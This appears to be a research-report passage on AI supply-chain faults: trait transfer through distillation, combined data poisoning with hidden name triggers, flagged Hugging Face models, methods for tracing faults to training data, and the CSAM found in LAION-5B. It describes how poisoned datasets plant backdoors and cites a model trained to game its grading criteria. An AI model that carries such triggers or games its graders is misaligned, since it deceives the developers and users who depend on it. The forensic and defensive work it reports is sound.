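| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits transfer far more strongly when the teacher and student share a base model, but they can also transfer when the base models differ. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability, so they may not apply to commercial practice. Distillation is more worrying when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. An investigator who finds a supplier's odd trait in a student therefore cannot conclude that the student and the supplier's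 model share a base model.

### Faults that belong to no single component

In all these cases, one upstream component carried the fault, even if nobody could see it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced faults that required two datasets, each of which appeared harmless by itself.

Researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written without the instruction, for users with other names or none. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the original 5,000 lists for just as many steps produced no German, so extra training time does not explain the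 result. The name alone does not explain it either, but it is essential. When the researchers removed the names from all the lists, the effect disappeared in each of the nine settings they tried.

Their explanation is that every list in the first dataset has two features, the number task and the name Michael, that could each account for the German. Training tends to link the German to whichever feature requires the smaller change to the model, which here is the task. Ordinary questions do not involve number lists, so the German never appears in the answers. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

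Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression model. With *n*<sub>p</sub> poisoned and *n*<sub>c</sub> clean examples, the share *L* of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q n*<sub>c</sub>))

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the trigger during training. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises *L* to about 0.76. These values of *a* and *c* were not measured independently, so the resemblance to the observed 0% and 72.0% is only weak evidence for the formula. The formula also does not predict that a large enough poisoned dataset can work alone,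 as about 50,000 lists did with Google's Gemma.

The effect also appears outside number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under an instruction to do so. Developers sometimes use such instructions in the hope that the model will misbehave only when told to. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary instruction. A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly, misreading 60.5% of marked digits as sevens with clean data added and 9.8% without it.

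Suppose that Hospital C's records show a pattern of dropping doctors' corrections and all carry the hospital's letterhead, while Hospital D's records are accurate and have no letterhead. Firm B fine-tunes a separate model on each dataset, tests both models and finds nothing wrong. It then trains the app on both datasets together, and the app drops doctors' corrections whenever a letterhead is present. Removing either dataset would prevent the fault, so both hospitals caused it under the but-for test, but few people would hold D accountable, because it supplied only correct records.

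Firm B could still diagnose the fault by removing datasets one at a time, but checking each dataset separately before training would not reveal it. Clarke and colleagues built their poisoned data deliberately and used small models, so nobody knows how often ordinary datasets combine this way. They suggest removing features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data, but have not tested this. If Firm B did so, it would need to record the sources outside the training text to be able to trace them.

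Some combined faults involve no training. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, split one between two text files that accompany a model: a script that handles its inputs and outputs, and a settings file. Together, the files changed what users saw without altering the parameters the model's maker had released.

### How far flawed models spread

Laboratory experiments show that descendants can inherit faults, but they don't measure how many descendants a flawed model has. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) investigated this for Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They started with 16,977 models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. Some had files that could run hidden code when a user loaded them. Others had backdoors built into their structure, or unsafe operations that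 ran during use.

| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, a code-sharing site | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Web apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

Users had downloaded the 419 derivatives 22,963 times. The database had flagged 43 of them, but the other 376 were not necessarily sound. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had 24 derivatives. Only four used a safer file format, and the scanner had not examined most of the 24. A warning on a model's page does not carry over to its derivatives, which get their own only if somebody scans them separately.

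The counts can mislead because the model mentioned most often in code is one that Hugging Face uses for software tests, and a mention of a flagged model harms nobody by itself. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked more closely at a smaller set of projects and found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that exposed the user to that model's flaw. None of the flaws in this closer analysis were backdoors.

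Most of the dangers in that analysis came from how a model's file was stored and loaded, and a derivative can lose such a flaw when its maker saves the model in a safer format. A fault like the one in the road-sign detector is in the parameters, so changing the format would not remove it. The study therefore shows how widely people reuse flawed models, but gives little evidence of how often learned faults pass down. Even the flaws it counted may rarely be inherited. Of the 3,765 flagged models whose makers named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged, although some parents may never have been scanned.

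Nguyen and colleagues analysed code for recurring patterns and found no checks in it on where a model had come from. They could link a derivative to its parent only when the derivative's maker had named the parent on Hugging Face, so the true number of descendants is probably higher than 419.

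## Tracing an error back to the training data

When a fault lies in a model's parameters, as in the road-sign detector, an investigator has to trace the error back to the training data. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples or datasets caused a model's behaviour. Most of them are substitutes for retraining the model without the suspect data and checking whether the behaviour changes.

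Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, define the effect of suspect data on a behaviour *B* as

τ = average over random seeds of (*B* with the suspect data − *B* without it)

Suppose Firm B's app drops doctors' corrections in 12% of notes after training on both hospitals' records, and in 2% after training without Hospital C's. Then τ is 10 percentage points. Two runs on identical data give slightly different models if they use different seeds, which determine random choices in training such as the order of the examples. Firm B should therefore average each percentage over several runs.

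Firm B can do this because it has only two datasets to remove and fine-tuning takes fairly little compute. Testing 10,000 records individually, with five seeds each, would take 50,000 training runs. For a base model, even one extra run may be too expensive. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) treat the effect of removing an example as the gold standard for its influence, but consider it infeasible to compute exactly.

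### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how removing training data would change a model's output, without retraining the model. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017.

The loss ℓ is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each parameter. Suppose that training on *n* examples has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss *R*, so that ∇*R*(θ) = 0. Now give one training example, *z*, a little extra weight ε. The new best parameters θ′ satisfy

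∇*R*(θ′) + ε ∇ℓ(*z*, θ′) = 0

Close to the old minimum, ∇*R*(θ′) is approximately *H*(θ′ − θ), where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*. Substituting this and solving gives

θ′ − θ ≈ −ε *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the change in the test loss. Per unit of extra weight, it is

*I*(*z*, test) = −∇ℓ(test, θ)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

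- ∇ℓ(*z*, θ), the gradient of the training loss, describes how *z* pushes on the parameters.
- *H*<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse Hessian, converts the push into movement. The parameters move far in directions where the average loss is flat. Where it rises steeply, the other examples hold them in place.
- ∇ℓ(test, θ), the gradient of the test loss, translates the movement into an effect on the test case.
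- The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the gradient. An example that pushes the same way as the test case lowers the test loss.

The investigator traces an error by using the wrong output as the test case. A low loss then means the model readily produces the error, and a strongly negative *I* means the training example *z* made the error more likely. Removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, so the predicted change in the loss is −*I*/*n*.

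A one-parameter model shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the model fits one number to the readings 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the squared error. The best value is their mean, 4. Here *H* is 1, and the gradient for the reading of 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing this reading will move the parameter by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The true mean of the other three is 2. The predicted shift is in the right direction but too small, because the formula treats a removal as a very small change. With thousands of readings, the difference would be negligible.

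Influence functions are harder to apply to neural networks, because training rarely stops at an exact minimum and the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10<sup>18</sup> entries. Practical methods therefore approximate the Hessian. EK-FAC, for example, approximates it layer by layer.

TRAK, a method from 2023, first shortens every gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It then treats the network as if it were a simple linear model. If φ is a shortened gradient and Φ is the table of these for all training examples, the score for example *i* is roughly

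φ(test)<sup>T</sup> (Φ<sup>T</sup>Φ)<sup>−1</sup> φ(*i*) × (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for that example. The matrix Φ<sup>T</sup>Φ replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert. The full method averages the scores over several trained models.

Swapping *z* and the test case does not change the value of the influence formula. Berdoz and colleagues use a related idea in their method, DABGO. They briefly train one copy of the model towards the output in question and another away from it. The training passages whose losses differ most between the two copies count as the most influential. This avoids computing a gradient for every training passage, but the score is an absolute value, so it does not show whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

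### Matching text

Another approach, which takes much less computation, is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long word-for-word matches between the output of the institute's OLMo models and their training text.

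These tools find overlap, which does not prove cause. The model might have produced the same sentence without the matching document if it had learned the content from a paraphrase elsewhere. Data can also cause a behaviour without resembling it, as the number lists that passed on a preference for owls did.

Text matching seems to work better for facts than for style. Berdoz and colleagues measured how much one further training step on the top-ranked passages changed the probability of a generated text. With a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, training on the top passage from BM25, a text-matching method, changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for the top passage from DABGO. With a model trained on literary texts, training on the top ten passages changed it by 103% for BM25 and 355% for DABGO, compared with 50% for ten random passages.

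### Two datasets that each suffice

Suppose, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals' clerks, that datasets A and B each suffice to produce a fault. Let *v* be 1 if a model trained on a given combination has the fault and 0 if it does not:

| Training data | *v* |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |

Leave-one-out, which removes one dataset at a time, gives A a score of *v*(A and B) − *v*(B only) = 1 − 1 = 0. B also scores 0, even though the fault is real.

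The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this result. It adds the datasets one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the change that its arrival makes. If A comes first, A gets 1 and B gets 0. If B comes first, the credits are reversed. Averaging the two orders gives each dataset one half. For *n* datasets, the value of dataset *i* is a sum over all groups *G* that do not contain it:

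φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*G*</sub> [ |*G*|! (*n* − |*G*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*G* with *i*) − *v*(*G*) ]

The values always add up to the effect of all the datasets together, and a dataset that never makes a difference gets 0.

Each dataset gets one half both when either alone suffices to cause the fault and when the fault needs both, as in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, so the number cannot be read as half of the blame. Removing either dataset cures a fault that needs both, but if each suffices, Firm B would have to remove both A and B. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases because it gives each dataset 1 when the fault needs both and 0 when either suffices, so an investigator should report both measures.

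The shares also depend on how the investigator divides the data into datasets. If A's supplier had delivered its data in two batches, each sufficient by itself, the three datasets would get one third each. The supplier's total would rise from one half to two thirds without any change in the data. The Shapley value also does not reflect care or intention, and courts have their own rules for harms with several sufficient causes.

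The exact value requires training on every combination of datasets. Twenty datasets have 1,048,576 combinations, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample.

Leave-one-out can fail outside artificial examples too. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied models that several data owners train together without showing one another their data. They proved that if some parameter setting minimises the loss on both clean data and planted data, then the settings that minimise the loss on any mixture of the two are exactly those that minimise both losses. This is because the loss on a mixture is a weighted sum of the two losses, and such a setting minimises each of them whatever the weights. If several owners hold the same planted data, removing one owner changes only the weights, so the fault stays. A flexible model can satisfy the condition for a backdoor, because clean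 inputs do not contain the trigger. The theorem assumes that training finds an exact minimum, which real training only approaches.

### From one misclassification to the planted data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for an investigator who has the training data and one misclassified input, and who suspects that someone planted training examples to cause the error. The method starts with all the training examples and groups them by the similarity of their gradients. It then makes the model approximately unlearn one group and checks the model's output on the misclassified input. If the output is unaffected, the method rules out that group. It repeats these steps until it can rule out no more examples, then flags those that remain. Shan and colleagues report that, across the attacks they tested, over 98.4% of the flagged examples were planted, and the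 method found 96.8% of the planted examples.

If two groups each sufficed for the error, one might expect this procedure to clear both. Rose and colleagues explain why it often does not. Approximate unlearning does not recreate a model that never had the data. It trains the model to spread its prediction evenly over all labels for the examples in question. In a simplified model of a backdoor, the probability of the wrong label changes from *p* to

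*p* + *r*(1/*C* − *p*)

where *r* is the share of the planted examples that the investigator unlearns and *C* is the number of labels. With *p* = 1, ten labels and half of the planted examples, the probability falls to 0.55. Retraining from scratch without that half would leave it at 1. The shortcut can therefore reveal a source that the ideal test would miss. It becomes less reliable as the planted data is spread more thinly: with a twentieth of the examples, the probability falls only to 0.955. Rose and colleagues also constructed attacks that exploit the difference between approximate and true unlearning. Their own method scores each owner by the gradients of its most suspicious examples, so a second guilty owner does not hide the first.

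Poison Forensics works less well on unbalanced data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested it on a set of small photographs with many more examples of some classes than of others. They put a trigger into 10% of the images and relabeled those images as one of the larger classes. Poison Forensics found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 83.1%. At these rates, it would flag about 270 images in a set of 1,000, and about 170 of those would be clean.

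The likely reason is that genuine examples of a large class also push the model towards that label. If the planted images carry the label "car" and the dataset is full of cars, the method can mistake ordinary photographs of cars for planted images. Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score for each example, using random noise with the label "car" as the test case. Genuine photographs of cars score highly on both tests, while planted images score highly only on the first. With this correction, accuracy rose to 99.2%, and the method flagged 0.8% of the clean images.

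A hospital that specialises in one condition would supply this kind of unbalanced data, so an investigator could wrongly accuse it. The corrected method works only when a targeted attack caused the error, and it failed on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy.

### Tests with a known answer

Investigators of real systems seldom know the true source of a behaviour, so they cannot check whether an attribution is right. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by teaching a language model made-up facts. They fine-tuned a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on documents about, for example, an invented function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned that value only from those documents. The team then asked the model about the value in a format that none of the documents used, and checked whether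 each attribution method ranked the right documents first.

TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document described each function, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. With the same change, EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that imitated the question's format but concerned another function reduced TRAK's rate almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were rare words that appeared in both the question and the source. Yu and colleagues point out that this makes their test unusually easy for text matching.

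A low score for each of the 50 documents is partly correct, because removing any one of them would change almost nothing, as with datasets A and B. But an investigator looking for the source needs the group to rank at the top, and unrelated documents ranked there instead.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss from which these methods compute gradients. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct word. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The two gradients are related by

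∇(usual loss) = (1 − *p*) × ∇(negative log-odds)

If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other gradient. The signal from a fact's source therefore gets weaker as the model learns the fact better. Averaging over all the words in a document weakens the signal further, because only a few of them state the fact.

In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. It found 35% with the new loss alone, 30% when the team instead counted only each document's ten highest-scoring words, and all of them with both changes. The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where the team removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. In the largest removals, accuracy on the facts fell by 40% when the modified TRAK chose the documents and by 8% when the original did.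 Both changes are recent, and the invented-fact tests covered only one-word answers.

Full retraining is a stricter check, though it is usually done on small models. Berdoz and colleagues took four generated texts, removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked as most influential (at most 0.6% of the training data), and retrained the model. The model was less likely to generate the texts when retrained without DABGO's top-ranked passages than without those of three other methods. This is weak evidence about commercial systems, because the test covered only four texts and used small models of an old design (GPT-2).

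Bouadi and colleagues used retraining to compare what caused a model's behavior with where its training data came from. Their model, which makes predictions from tables, learned from 5,000 artificial tasks, each with a record of how the team had generated it. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered ROC-AUC, a standard accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for removing a random 5%.

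The team also studied tasks with misleading shortcuts, patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason. TracIn, a rival method, was better than the influence function at finding tasks whose records mentioned such shortcuts. But among these tasks, removing those chosen by the influence function had the larger effect. The difference was small, but it is a measured example of an error's origin differing from its cause.

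### Behaviour learned through rewards

Developers now often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the training examples are responses the model itself wrote, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used a set of tools called BehaviorTrace to test whether attribution methods can find the responses that caused a behaviour.

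The planted behaviour was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short round of ordinary training introduced this link, and early in the reinforcement stage some responses containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the bonus responses reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect, so the bonus responses were a cause of the behaviour.

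Between 38% and 42% of the responses the attribution methods selected were the right ones, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better on two of the three seeds. In this type of training, a step changes the model only if the rewards within a group of responses differ, and the bonus created such differences. Gradient size therefore shows at which steps the model was learning, but not what it was learning.

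Nautiyal then compared individual responses, after correcting for how fluent they were. The scores below give the chance of ranking a response with the planted word above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

An investigator who saw only the first run would conclude that direction is useless, while one who saw only the second would conclude that direction works and size does not. A company usually has only one training run for a real product, so it could not notice such a reversal. Even within the second run, a new sample of responses from the same saved model reduced the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53. However, the gradient of the planted word itself pointed in the expected direction on all three seeds, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that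 the evidence is concentrated in a few words. The experiment used a small model and one artificial behaviour, and the comparison relied on newly generated responses because the original text was not saved in the training logs.

### Building tracing into training

Instead of reconstructing the source afterwards, a developer can train the model to report it. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each training dataset a tag and train the model on two versions of every example. In the ordinary version, the model learns to give the answer. In the other, a special marker comes before the question, and the model learns to give the answer followed by the dataset's tag. The total loss is

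*L* = *L*<sub>standard</sub> + β *L*<sub>debug</sub>

where β sets the weight of the second task. Users get ordinary answers, and a developer who adds the marker also gets a tag. The marker works like the trigger of a backdoor, here for a harmless purpose.

The team trained two models, each with eight billion parameters, on five datasets, four in ordinary fine-tuning and one in a later reinforcement stage. On new questions from these datasets, the models gave the right tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time. A separate classifier, a much smaller language model trained to guess the dataset from the answer, was right 98.0% and 98.6% of the time.

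The ranking changed when Mo and colleagues turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions and asked for only a letter. The outside methods' scores fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero, while DebugLM still named the right dataset for most questions. A single letter gives the outside methods almost nothing to match, but DebugLM can still use the question. An outside classifier that also received the question might have done better.

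The classifier reached 98% on ordinary answers by recognising what each dataset's answers look like, without any information about how the main model produced them. DebugLM may also have learned mainly to recognise which dataset a question and answer resemble. Mo and colleagues did not retrain the model without a tagged dataset to see whether the behaviour disappeared, so their results show that the tags match the datasets but not that those datasets caused the answers. If the model learned a medical error from its base model's training text, it might still attach the medical dataset's tag.

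For questions that drew on two sources, the models output the correct tags for both in more than 99% of cases. However, the test was lenient because it allowed ten attempts per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, even among wrong ones.

DebugLM cannot trace anything in a model that already exists, and the base models in these experiments had no tags for their own training data. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags. A downstream firm that receives a tagged model must therefore trust the developer who attached the tags.

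### What an investigator needs

| Method | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Retraining without the suspect data | The training data, the training procedure and enough computing power |
| Influence functions and TRAK | The candidate data and the model's parameters |
| Text matching | The candidate data and the output |
| Poison Forensics | The training data, the parameters and an error that came from planted data |
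| DebugLM | Control over training, and the marker afterwards |

Commercial developers often let customers send questions to a model but keep its parameters and design secret. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied what an outsider can do in this situation. The outsider can train a stand-in model on the same data and compute influence scores on that. This worked reasonably well when the stand-in had the same general design as the original, even if it was a different size. It failed when the stand-in's design was chosen at random, even after the team had trained the stand-in to imitate the original's outputs.

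All these experiments assumed that the outsider had the full training data. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption partly by pointing to laws that require developers to publish summaries of their data. But an outsider who has only a summary cannot compute a gradient for an individual document or retrain the model without that document.

Some methods also require developers to save information during training. For a small image classifier with 100 contributors, Jia and colleagues stored 150 intermediate versions of the model and the contributors' updates, which took about 15 gigabytes. Doing the same for a large language model would take far more space.

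How much Firm B can find out about its medical app depends on how it obtained the base model. If Firm A published the parameters, Firm B can compute influence scores for every record from Hospitals C and D. If Firm A only fine-tunes the model on its own servers at Firm B's request, Firm B can still order new versions trained without C's records, without D's, and without either. If the version trained without either hospital's records still drops corrections, those records are not needed to produce the fault, and the base model becomes the most likely source. Firm B cannot trace the fault further unless Firm A provides access to its training text, and a patient or hospital usually has even less access than Firm B.

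## Abuse images in two datasets: LAION-5B and NudeNet

Attribution methods trace a model's behaviour back to its data. Forward tracing starts from a dataset found to contain material it should not, and looks for every model made from it. Researchers and charities faced this task after finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in two widely used image datasets, LAION-5B in 2023 and NudeNet in 2025.

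LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, compiled it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. LAION published the links and some computed information about each image, but not the images, so anyone who wanted to train a model on them had to download them from the original sites. Each laboratory's copy therefore varied with the date of the download, and LAION could not recall any of the copies.

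### How researchers searched LAION-5B

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) quotes a LAION engineer who warned in 2021 that, although the team had tried to remove illegal links, "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later. A tip from another researcher eventually reached David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the misuse of online services.

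Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several kinds of automated search. Most American institutions may not lawfully view such images, so his team never looked at them. Interviewed by Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained the steps:

- PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or slightly edits an image. It compares the fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The team submitted links that LAION's own labels marked as probably explicit.
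- The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that may lawfully view the material, checked the matches and removed errors.
- The team then searched for the nearest neighbours of the confirmed images. A model had already converted every image in the dataset into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images of similar content. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
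- A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, looked for images that were not yet on any list. C3P reviewed the highest-scoring ones.
- The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) supplied ordinary file hashes, which match only if the file is exactly the same.

The search covered more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The team found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. Neither number is an estimate of the total, because lists of known images are incomplete and about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. A model trained before those links died could have used the images behind them. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

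### Why LAION's own screening missed them

LAION had screened the dataset before releasing it, using CLIP, a pre-trained model from OpenAI that scores how well text describes an image. LAION used it to compare each image with a set of unwanted keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords were poorly chosen. A few were legal terms about age, but CLIP had learned from captions, which seldom use legal language.

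A second screening tool, also built on CLIP, estimated how likely each image was to be explicit. It worked fairly well here, labelling as explicit most of the abuse images that Thiel's team later confirmed. But LAION kept the labelled entries in the dataset and let users decide whether to exclude them. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion text-to-image models trained on a broad selection that included these entries. A classifier for explicit images also isn't designed to tell legal images from illegal ones.

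Checking the dataset against lists of known abuse images would have been much more effective. Thiel said that LAION could have removed every known image while compiling the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION (2024) agrees that automated filters alone are not reliable enough and now recommends such lists to anyone who collects images from the web.

Other projects reused the screening tool. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) notes that the makers of CommonPool, another large web dataset, used a modified version of LAION's classifier. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that CommonPool also overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on the same web archive. Anything the classifier missed in one dataset could easily have passed into the other.

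### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published the report. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. It urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links.

Publishing a corrected version was hard because anyone with the old list could compare it with the new one, and the missing entries would be a directory of abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that this had made him less optimistic about cleaning the dataset.

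LAION solved the problem by removing far more than it needed to. It obtained over 16 million hashes of known images and links from C3P and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of LAION-5B's images that it had computed in early 2023 to stop people swapping in false images, so nobody at LAION had to open a suspect link. LAION deleted the 2,236 matches it found, along with tens of millions of other entries that its classifier and keyword filters had flagged as risky. The less strict of the two new versions, released on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, has about 65 million fewer entries than the original, so only about one in 29,000 of the missing entries is a match. Holders of an old copy can delete everything that is absent from the new list without learning which links were illegal.

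LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the matched links were probably dead, and argues that this figure refutes claims of many thousands. Its argument holds only for images the partner organisations already knew about. LAION also used exact hashes, which miss resized copies that PhotoDNA would recognise. The 3,114 hashes Thiel gave LAION produced only 1,714 matches, so exact matching may well have missed some entries his team had flagged.

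No one can say how many holders of old copies cleaned or deleted them. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

### From the dataset to the models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best-known model descended from LAION-5B, and its ancestry is unusually well documented. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes this sequence:

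LAION-2B-en → version 1.1 → version 1.2 → version 1.5

LAION-2B-en is the part of LAION-5B with English captions. At each step after the first, the developers continued training an earlier version on a subset of LAION-2B-en, chosen by estimated visual appeal. Version 1.5 comes directly from 1.2, not from 1.3 or 1.4.

Even this detailed record doesn't show which images the model learned from. According to the card, the model first trained for 237,000 steps on LAION-2B-en, with 2,048 images per step. That is about 485 million images, roughly a quarter of the 2 billion in the collection. A given abuse image might not have been among them, and it might or might not have been in the later subsets, so only someone with the training logs could tell whether the model was trained on it.

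*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traces LAION-5B forward to PLIP, a model for medical pathology images, whose developers used 32,000 images from LAION-5B without rigorous filtering. It warns that PLIP's training data may have included abuse images. But if the 3,226 suspected items were spread evenly through LAION-5B, a random selection of 32,000 images would have only about a 2% chance of containing one, and a selection of pathology slides would be even less likely to contain one. PLIP's own data was therefore probably clean, even though the model descends from a contaminated dataset.

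For many commercial models, nobody outside the company can confirm which datasets the model was trained on. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen as trained on parts of LAION-5B. Google told 404 Media that Imagen had never used LAION-5B, and that only its first research version, which was never released, had used the smaller LAION-400M. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that it is difficult to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION's datasets, because developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data. The controversy over LAION-5B gives them another reason for caution. Stanford could examine the dataset only because LAION had published it, and Thiel suspects that undisclosed datasets have the same problem to varying degrees.

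### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The dataset went offline within a day. In the December 2023 interview, Thiel knew of no models that had been removed, though he thought the models caused most of the harm. He said there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them adapted to produce explicit images.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway, which had released the model, took it down days after a researcher asked why it was still public. Runway described this as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, and did not mention the abuse images. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. The article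 also reports that the model and hundreds of its derivatives were still available on another site.

A community copy was on Hugging Face itself by 7 September 2024. An archived Hugging Face page from November 2025 shows about 2.36 million downloads of this copy in a month. That figure includes automatic downloads by software, so it is not the number of users, but the removal clearly did little to reduce the model's use.

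A host could find exact copies automatically by matching their file hashes to the original's, but this would miss derivatives because any further training changes the file. As with the flawed models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a derivative is traceable only if its maker named the parent model.

### Did the contaminated data cause the ability?

Stanford's announcement said that image generators "are trained directly on CSAM", but its report is more cautious about how much this explains why some of them can produce such material. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the report says that the abuse images do not necessarily have a drastic influence on a model's output beyond its ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, but that they "likely" have some influence. It describes repeated images as a greater concern, because repetition could reinforce the likeness of particular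 victims. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5 acknowledges that the model partly memorised duplicated images.

The direct test would be to retrain the model without the abuse images and compare what the two versions can produce. Nobody can lawfully do this because the output would be illegal, so the evidence is indirect.

Stability AI used LAION's classifier to filter adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that this filtering coincided with less explicit use, and that the 1.x models became the dominant tools for making non-consensual sexual images. But people who wanted such images could have stayed with the older models, so the pattern doesn't show how much the filter changed what version 2.0 could do. Later researchers still obtained explicit images from the 2.x models.

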